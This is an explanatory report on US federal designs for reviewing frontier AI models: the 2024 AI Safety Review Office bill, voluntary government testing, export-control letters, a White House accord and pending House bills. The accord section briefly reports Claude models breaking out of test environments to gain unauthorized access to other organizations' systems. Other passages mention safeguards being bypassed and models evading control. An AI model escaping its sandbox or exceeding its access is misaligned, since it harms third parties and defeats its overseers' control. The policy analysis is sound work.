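# A Federal AI Safety Review Office: Mandate, Design and Precedents in US Regulation

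## What is the proposed AI Safety Review Office?

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office is a proposed US federal agency within the Department of Commerce that would examine the most capable AI models before their developers release them. The office could forbid a model's release if the model could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a serious cyberattack, and its developer had not done enough to prevent that.

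Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the bill to create the AI Safety Review Office, S. 5616, on December 19, 2024. Republican Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King joined him. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), never came to a vote. Later bills would set up other kinds of federal reviewers, but the office's name comes from this one, and its procedure is detailed enough to trace a model through it and see where the procedure fails.

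### Frontier models and their risks

The AI models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust gradually during training as they process text, images or other data. Developers can count the arithmetic operations used in training, and the count is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, because using more computation has generally produced better models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to use the operation count instead. The count above which a model falls under a rule is the rule's compute threshold.

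The customary threshold is 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used it to decide which developers had to report to the Commerce Department, and the 2024 Senate bill adopted it. Recent state laws on frontier models and a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, use the same number, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Senate bill also defines a large data center as one able in theory to perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a center would reach the threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a third of that speed, it would need about five weeks.

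The bill addresses the risks that a model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN risks) or carry out cyberattacks (cyber risks). The sponsors had set out their evidence in an April 2024 letter from four members of the U.S. Senate (2024). They quoted Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, who told a Senate committee that a handful of people with strong enough AI tools might one day devise a new chemical, biological or cyber weapon without anyone noticing. They also cited an experiment in which a researcher got a chatbot to produce instructions for a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives.

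In the letter, the senators acknowledge a weakness in this evidence: a dedicated person, especially one with training, could already find much of the information online. They were worried about a single tool that gathers the information and gives it to a non-expert who types simple questions. On this view, a model is dangerous to the extent that it adds to what people can do without it, which the bill calls "baseline risk."

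The worry about cyber risks has since become more concrete. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) credits the model's "unprecedented cyber capabilities" with a marked shift in the policy debate, most visibly among senior Trump administration officials.

Finding out whether a model carries such risks requires an evaluation, a structured test of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. These are separate questions because a model that has learned a good deal of virology may still refuse to help with a pathogen, and that refusal may fail when a user rephrases the request. One common method is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to get harmful output from the model.

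### How Congress makes an agency

The office would need a statute because a federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. *Organizing Executive Branch Agencies* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) quotes the Supreme Court's description of agencies as "creatures of statute". Congress passes a law that establishes the office, specifies its place in the executive branch and lists its functions. The President then appoints and supervises the officials who run it.

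Department heads can also set up offices on their own authority, under a general "housekeeping" law, and many existing offices began that way. A Secretary of Commerce could open an AI office next week and assign it any work the department may already do. But a Secretary can't give an office powers the department lacks, so the office could forbid a company to release a product only if Congress authorized it by law.

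Such an act seldom contains all the detail. Congress may leave much of it to the agency, provided the law supplies what the courts call an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency's choices. The agency then writes regulations, which bind companies much as a statute does. Typically it publishes a draft, takes public comments and issues a final version. A court can strike down the regulation if it is arbitrary or goes beyond what the statute allows. The 2024 Senate bill names the risks and outlines the procedure, but it leaves the office to write the test, the scoring guide and the measure of baseline risk in its first year.

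*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023) describes a two-step practice that Congress has followed, with exceptions, since the nineteenth century. An authorization sets up a program, defines what it may do, and often names a sum that Congress may later provide. An appropriation lets the agency spend money. The last section of S. 5616 authorizes $50 million for the office. Even if Congress had passed the bill, the office would have had nothing to spend until a second law appropriated the money, and that law could have provided less.

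### From framework to bill

On April 16, 2024, Romney, Reed, Moran and King wrote to Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, who led the Senate's working group on AI. They attached a two-page *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which proposed requirements at three stages. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing hardware would verify the identity of large customers and report them. Developers would notify an overseer before they began to train a frontier model, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. Before release, they would undergo an evaluation and obtain a license. Licenses would be tiered by risk. A low-risk model might qualify for open-source release, in which anyone can download the weights, while a riskier one might be available only to vetted customers.

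The senators left open who the overseer would be. They listed four possibilities.

- An interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), through which several departments jointly examine foreign investments for threats to national security.
- The Commerce Department, through its standards institute, NIST, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls.
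- The Energy Department, for its supercomputing, its national laboratories and its long practice with classified information.
- A new agency, on the ground that frontier models pose risks that "do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions".

The proposed office would combine AI scientists and engineers with specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security, some of them on loan from other agencies, regardless of where in the federal government it was placed.

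In an early reply, *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that the framework dealt only with misuse. It warned that increasingly autonomous systems might be hard to control and could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them meant well. The sponsors did not adopt this point in their bill, which forbids the office to require the evaluation for anything except CBRN and cyber risks. The bill leaves all other dangers to a study that the office must send to Congress every two years.

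The working group's report largely omitted catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). Romney complained to Roll Call that there had been "no regulatory action taken yet" against the most dangerous uses of AI. He and his colleagues spent the following months turning the framework into a bill.

The bill combines two of the four options for where to place the overseer. It puts the office in the Commerce Department, under a new Under Secretary whom the Senate must confirm. It also requires the office to coordinate with eight named agencies, from the Energy Department to the National Security Agency, each of which must lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The bill adds radiological threats to the framework's list of risks and drops the license, the tiers and the notice before training. Dropping the license is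 the largest change, because a developer no longer needs approval before release, although the office can still block it.

Romney introduced the bill fifteen days before the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, and bills that have not passed by the end of a Congress lapse. The tracker in FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists only one action on the bill, its introduction. *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), a statement the advocacy group Center for AI Policy released the day after the introduction, praised the bill but conceded that it came too late for that Congress.

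### The bill, step by step

The bill covers models that were trained using more than 10^26 operations, are "accessible to users in the United States", and are either broadly capable and general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. The sponsors describe these models as "still yet to be developed" in the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. The Commerce Secretary would have to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, but only Congress could make them.

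The office's first task is to design the evaluation within a year of enactment. The evaluation must measure whether a model can produce outputs that raise CBRN or cyber risks above the baseline, which the bill defines as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a frontier model. It must also allow an assessment of the model's weights and the kinds of data the developer trained it on. The office also writes a rubric, a standard guide for interpreting the results, which covers whether the developer has built in enough safeguards against dangerous outputs. A model could therefore prove highly capable of producing such outputs and still pass if its safeguards are adequate.

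The developer, rather than the office, evaluates the model and submits the results. The sponsors' summary calls this a "take-home test". The developer also submits written notice that it intends to deploy the model. Under the bill, deploying a model means releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the company, which includes publishing the weights for anyone to download.

The Under Secretary may open a review after receiving the notice. The reviewers then apply the rubric to the developer's results and decide whether the developer has sufficiently reduced the risk of dangerous outputs. They also check that the developer has complied with the rest of the act. They can call in the other agencies and demand any additional materials the Under Secretary considers necessary. The bill is unclear about whether "materials" would include access to the model itself, which would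 let the office check the developer's results by running its own tests.

The review must end within 90 days after the Under Secretary accepts the notice, and the developer must be told the outcome within 5 days after that. The Under Secretary may prohibit deployment on finding that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" CBRN or cyber risks to national security, and anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model risks prison.

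A developer who receives a prohibition is entitled to an explanation and can challenge the decision in two ways. The developer can request a re-review by submitting new materials, presumably after strengthening the safeguards. Unlike the first review, this one is mandatory, and the office must conduct it ahead of other work and within 90 days of receiving the request. The developer can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision.

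The bill also requires owners of very large data centers to report where the facilities are and who owns them. Cloud providers and sellers of advanced chips must follow know-your-customer standards when dealing with foreign persons. They must record who the customer is, who ultimately owns the business and where the product will operate, and report transactions that could threaten national security. Developers must follow red-teaming standards during training and cybersecurity standards to prevent theft of the model weights.

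### One model through the calendar

Suppose the office is operating and a developer has finished a model and run the test. The Under Secretary accepts the developer's notice on March 1. In the worst and slowest case the bill allows, the office uses each period in full and prohibits the model twice, and the developer files each request on the day it learns of the decision.

| Step | Time allowed | Days since acceptance | Latest date |
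|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary accepts the notice | – | 0 | March 1 |
| First review ends | 90 days | 90 | May 30 |
| Developer learns of the prohibition | 5 days | 95 | June 4 |
| Re-review ends | 90 days | 185 | September 2 |
| Developer learns that the prohibition stands | 5 days | 190 | September 7 |
| Secretary decides the appeal | 90 days | 280 | December 6 |

The total is 280 days, a little over nine months, not counting the weeks or months a developer may need to build and test better safeguards. A developer who asks for a re-review without better safeguards has little reason to expect a different answer.

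Most models would presumably clear the process faster. A model that the office reviews and does not prohibit would wait at most 95 days, and one that it chooses not to review would have no waiting period. The bill does not require a re-review before an appeal, so a developer who thinks the office is wrong could appeal directly to the Secretary and have an answer by day 185.

The clock for a re-review starts when the office receives the request, but the clock for a first review starts at "acceptance" of the notice. The bill does not define acceptance or set a deadline for it, so an office that was short of staff or wanted more time with a difficult model could keep finding the paperwork incomplete. The bill also sets no consequence for a review that overruns its 90 days. But the Under Secretary may prohibit a model only after telling the developer of the finding within 5 days of the review's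 completion, so an office that misses that deadline loses the power to prohibit the model based on that review.

### Gaps in the drafting

The Under Secretary "may initiate" a review but does not have to, and the bill gives no criteria for choosing which models to review. Some discretion makes sense, because a small office should not have to spend three months on a minor variant of a model it has already examined. But an Under Secretary who opposed the reviews could legally conduct none at all. The only check is an annual report to Congress with the number of reviews and their outcomes.

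More seriously, no clause expressly forbids a developer to release a model while the first review is pending. Section 8 requires the developer to run the test, notify the office and submit the results, but it sets no interval between the notice and the release. Section 9 makes it illegal to deploy a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but no prohibition exists until the Under Secretary makes a decision. Read literally, these sections would allow a developer to release a model the day after notifying the office.

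The sponsors can hardly have meant that, since the bill's heading for the procedure is "Pre-Deployment review". If the model runs on the developer's servers, a late prohibition might still help, since the developer could cut off access. If the developer has published the weights, the prohibition comes too late to matter because other people already have copies on their own machines.

Commerce could probably close this gap itself. The bill lets the Secretary issue regulations on timelines for the duties in section 8, and a rule requiring notice at least 95 days before release would cover the exposed period. (The gap doesn't arise after a prohibition, because nothing in the bill lifts the ban during a re-review or an appeal.) But the bill doesn't require the Secretary to issue such a rule, and a developer could argue in court that a waiting period is a new restriction that Congress never enacted.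 Congress could settle the matter by adding a sentence to the statute that requires the waiting period.

The bill's definition of a frontier model includes only models accessible to users in the United States, but the review is supposed to happen before release, when outside users have no access. Read literally, the definition excludes each model when its developer should be filing the notice and covers it only after release. The April framework had no such access condition. The drafters probably added it to cover foreign models that Americans use and exclude those that nobody offers in the country.

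A court could get around this by counting the developer's own American employees as users, or by reading "a person seeking to deploy a covered model" to cover models that will meet the definition once released. The second reading is more natural, and judges try to avoid interpretations that leave a statute without effect. Still, a company facing a prohibition would raise the point, and the wording "accessible, or intended to be accessible" would have prevented that argument.

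The bill text contains no presumption of approval, although the sponsors' summary says it includes "a presumption of approval to prevent unnecessary roadblocks to deployment." The Center for AI Policy commended the bill for this presumption, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce* reported it as part of the legislation. Perhaps the sponsors meant the structure as a whole, in which a developer may go ahead unless the Under Secretary acts. That resembles the notice-and-wait review used by regulators elsewhere, in which a maker notifies an agency and may proceed after a set time unless the agency objects, but the bill sets no waiting period. A presumption in the legal sense would also establish how the office should decide a close case, which the bill does not do. If the test results are ambiguous, the words "insufficiently mitigated" could mean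 either that the Under Secretary must let the model go ahead or that the Under Secretary may prohibit it because the developer has not shown that it is safe.

Finally, the appeal stays within the Department of Commerce, going from an Under Secretary to the Secretary, and the bill has no clause on judicial review. It mentions courts only in the enforcement section, which lets the Attorney General enforce the act in federal district court. A developer could still turn to general administrative law, which allows courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's authority, but that law was not designed for 90-day product decisions. The bill sets no deadline for a judge to rule and does not specify whether a developer must complete the re-review and the appeal before going to court. If so, on the calendar above, the developer of a model that was ready in March would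 first get to court in December.

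## What does the federal government already do to test AI models?

The federal government already tests some frontier models before release, but only when their developers agree. A center in the Commerce Department runs evaluations under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a second, partly classified process under the Treasury and the security agencies. Neither process lets officials forbid a release. But that same month, Commerce used an export-control letter with a doubtful legal basis to force two Anthropic models out of use for eighteen days.

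### The Commerce Department's testing center

The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after Executive Order 14110. It put the institute in NIST, which doesn't regulate companies, and the institute had no power to regulate them either. No statute established the institute, so a later Secretary of Commerce could change its name and purpose without asking Congress.

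In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and the British government's AI Safety Institute then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published reports on both that year. This went further than the 2024 Senate bill in one respect, because government testers worked with the models themselves.

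Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new center "pro-innovation" and "pro-science", and Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the center would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but would still write guidance and evaluate systems for safety and vulnerabilities.

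The following spring, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed to let the center examine new models before release for cybersecurity, misuse and other national security risks, the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported on May 5. With OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already signed up, that made five of the leading American developers.

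The center's second renaming followed an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Researchers normally keep that term for systems far more capable than people, but in federal documents it now means AI in general. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had the new term by the next day, and the center probably changed its name at about the same time. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

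NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks. The center is the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and it makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators. It leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, and helps write voluntary standards.

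The center also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The staff who look for dangers in a company's model therefore work for an organization that must also defend that company's commercial position overseas. This does not necessarily corrupt the testing, but the combination would be harder to justify for a regulator with the power to block products.

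The center's public reporting seems to have stopped in the summer of 2026. The latest news that NIST, under its new name, listed for the center was still an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. Testing may well have continued, since the agreements with developers don't have to lead to public reports. But without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the center tested a recent American model or how well the model did.

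### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and technology executives.

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defense of computer systems. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to find and verify software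 flaws and distribute patches. Other agencies must help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

Section 3, on testing, applies to any "covered frontier model". Agencies must develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and determine the score at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the determination after consulting other officials. The order has no compute threshold.

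This approach measures the worrying ability directly, whereas a compute threshold only estimates it. It has two drawbacks. A developer can count its own training operations but can't run a classified test, so it has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. The definition also covers only cyber risks, so the order would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The 2024 Senate bill would cover that model if the developer had used enough computation.

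For covered models, the order calls for a voluntary framework with three parts.

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition.
2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government can choose together which trusted partners get the model early.

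The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to trusted partners, and the order doesn't specify how long they should have the model before the public does. News reports, including Mitchell's, described the period only as a review before release. Thirty days is a maximum, so the order would allow a developer planning to give its partners access on September 1 to give the government access on August 2 or August 25. The 2024 Senate bill, by comparison, gives reviewers 90 days.

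The Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. They consult Commerce (through the director of NIST), the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser. The order doesn't name Commerce's testing center. It also contains no procedure for handling a bad result, such as finding a model too dangerous, demanding better safeguards or hearing an appeal.

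Section 3 of the order ends with a statement that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for such a requirement, but the order does not rule out requiring permission under other laws. A later section preserves the powers agencies already have under those laws, and Commerce used one of them within ten days. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

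### The export-control letters

Export controls require companies to get a license before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers most of the rules for products with both civilian and military uses. Some disclosures inside the United States also count as exports. If an engineer in California gives controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law treats this as an export to the colleague's home country, known as a "deemed export".

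On June 12, 2026, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The letter required a license before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could access either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that it couldn't identify and block only foreign users at such short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a U.S. official had confirmed that Commerce sent the letter.

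Another American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards. A user who did so could then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and common to other developers' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were good enough, and the government had no published standard for deciding that, which the Senate bill's rubric was meant to do. It also hadn't explained why it singled out Anthropic. The Department of War had labeled the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting it.

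Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular kind of transaction now needs a license. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before it issues a public rule. The letters usually concern specific customers, but this one applied to nearly every foreigner.

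Its legal basis was weak in at least two ways. The letter cited a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also restricted Canadians and Britons. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. But as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues, neither provision establishes that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The user receives answers, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers.

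Commerce had taken the narrower view for years. Mayer Brown cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not consider remote use of cloud software an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give the bureau authority over remote access. Its sponsors would have little reason to propose the bill if the bureau already had that authority.

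Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling access begins to resemble handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule already exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to the source code. The comparison favors Anthropic, but a court might find it less persuasive if distillation proved much easier than reverse engineering object code.

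The government changed course before any court ruled on the letter. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations and their foreign staff, along with Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining restrictions on June 30, writing that a license was "no longer required", as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had by then added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and it planned to restore access the next day. After the withdrawal, the government could also argue that the lawsuit was moot.

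The episode shows that an administration can stop a model faster than the proposed office could, and with far fewer procedural protections for the developer. Under the 2024 bill, a developer would at least know the test in advance, receive an explanation and have a right to appeal.

An export-control letter is also poorly matched to the danger. This one shut the models down completely only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality. A developer that had verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to attack a hospital's computers. Such letters would be even weaker against a model whose weights anyone can download, because the export rules exempt software already in wide circulation.

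### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. The administration had not published it by October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. The article lists basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers, who may see it and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A restriction on sharing could affect joint testing of the kind that the American and British institutes did in 2024.

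The order expressly does not create a license, which is a permission a person must have before acting. But the events of June help explain why someone would use the word. On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still under restriction, another developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government before launch and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. According to Mayer Brown, the company called this a "short-term step" and hoped to work out "a repeatable process for future model releases".

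A developer that has seen a competitor suddenly lose its best products has good reason to wait for the government's approval, even if no law requires it. But the evidence of coercion is circumstantial. The second developer may have wanted a staged release anyway, to give defenders time to fix flaws that its models could find. A company willing to go to court could also test whether Commerce has the power that makes its requests hard to refuse.

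If the framework works like a license, it lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to companies. They need to know which models require approval, what the standard is and how long a decision may take. Because the framework is unpublished, the public can't see any of this, and a new developer might not even know what established developers have agreed to.

### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, the day he signed the renaming order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.

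First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. It should monitor cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure that its models don't break into computer systems on their own. An internal team then checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and oversees the fixes.

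The accord's passage on models breaking into systems responds to several incidents. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had also reported incidents. The passage makes the accord broader than the 2024 Senate bill, which would evaluate models only for dangerous outputs. If a model started an attack during its developer's own tests, before anyone filed a notice, the damage would be done before the bill's review began.

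The accord is much weaker on enforcement. The company chooses its auditor, and the reported terms give the government no access to the models and no right to see the audit. They set no common standard for passing, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

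### Which arrangements bind a developer?

| Arrangement | What it asks of a developer | Does it bind the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with the Commerce testing center | Access to new models for evaluation | No developer has to sign one |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | Access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No; the order directs only federal agencies |
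| Export-control letters to Anthropic | A license before foreign persons could use two models | Yes, from June 12 to June 30, 2026, unless a court had struck the requirement down |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No; it creates no regulatory requirement |

Only the June 12 letter carried legal penalties, and it applied to one company. Commerce withdrew the letter but did not give up its claim that it is allowed to send another. None of these arrangements requires a developer outside them to notify the government of a new model or wait for an answer before releasing it.

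## What other federal designs has Congress been offered?

Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, as Bullis reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). The bills on frontier models differ mainly in who decides whether a model is safe enough: federal testers, private firms with a federal license, or Congress itself, through a ban. Most of these bills, none of which has become law, would put the reviewer in the Commerce Department, as the 2024 Senate bill did.

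### Testing by the government

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Anyone who released such a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

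This is stricter than the testing in the 2024 Senate bill, because federal staff could examine the model themselves. But this bill only requires developers to participate before releasing a model. It sets no passing score, so a developer could still release a model that did badly. The program is partly meant to find out what rules would make sense, and the Energy Secretary would use its results to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

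Lawmakers introduced another bill of this type, the American AI Security Act, on September 18, 2026. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes the bill's central requirement as mandatory, unlike the testing under Executive Order 14409.

The House Science Committee prefers to keep testing voluntary. On June 25, 2026, it advanced H.R. 9363, a bill by California Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the Commerce testing center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could then no longer close the center or change its purpose at will, but the law would expire after five years.

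The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would let developers sign agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations, including of CBRN and cyber risks. The center's director would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority" but could send assessments directly to the National Security Council, so a worrying result could reach people with other powers.

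The bill also bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company's related activities with information the company gave the center. The clause is meant to encourage disclosure, since few companies would volunteer material that could lead to an enforcement case. But it would cause a problem if Congress later created a regulator, which could not act on a developer's files even if they had revealed a weakness to the center. The ban covers only information that a company has "shared with or provided to" the director, so the center's own test results may fall outside it, but the bill doesn't settle the point.

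### A ban written into law

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

Such a department would enforce a ban already set by Congress instead of weighing each model's risks against its safeguards. It would still have to decide whether a particular model had a forbidden trait, which would depend heavily on the definitions. In November, Reason magazine objected that the ban would criminalize today's AI. The same month, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

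### Private verifiers with a federal license

The House has done the most work on a design that lies between voluntary testing and a ban. On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Two more members of each party joined them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

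The draft relies on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the Commerce testing center would license to assess AI developers. Each frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire an IVO, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The IVO would check whether the company followed its own safety plan and whether the plan was good enough.

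In July the two sponsors introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. It moves licensing from the testing center to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint without a Senate vote. The bill gives this official many duties but hardly mentions staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted an "unprepared, underpowered office" as a result.

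### How the FRONTIER Act's verification would work

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large frontier developer would first have to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The framework would explain how the developer judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, protects the weights from theft, and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

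A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident counts only if the model gave someone help with a weapon beyond what was publicly available, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The 2024 bill's evaluation did not cover models that evade control.

Frontier developers of any size must also publish a report on each new model, with its risk assessments and their results. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" the release, so a developer could post it on launch day. The bill has no waiting period like the one the 2024 bill seems to have intended.

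Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has followed its framework. The auditor gets access to records, staff and systems. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the audit. But a company that follows a poor framework perfectly could still get an excellent audit.

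For that reason, the largest developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. To get a license, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate. The government would set minimum requirements for assessments, but applicants would supply much of the detailed method.

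The IVO's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation," which the bill defines as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Taken literally, this is permissive. If a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an incident that kills 10,000 people, the expected toll is one life, so a model that sped up medical research even slightly might pass. An IVO could reasonably weigh a disaster more heavily than its expected toll, but the bill doesn't instruct it to, and two IVOs could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

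An IVO must report at least every six months, and the Under Secretary receives the report at the same time as the company. If a report arrived on March 1, the company would have until March 15 to tell the IVO how it would fix any problems. The IVO would then have seven days, until March 22 at the latest, to give its opinion on whether the fixes were adequate. By March 31 the company would have to send the findings and that opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report.

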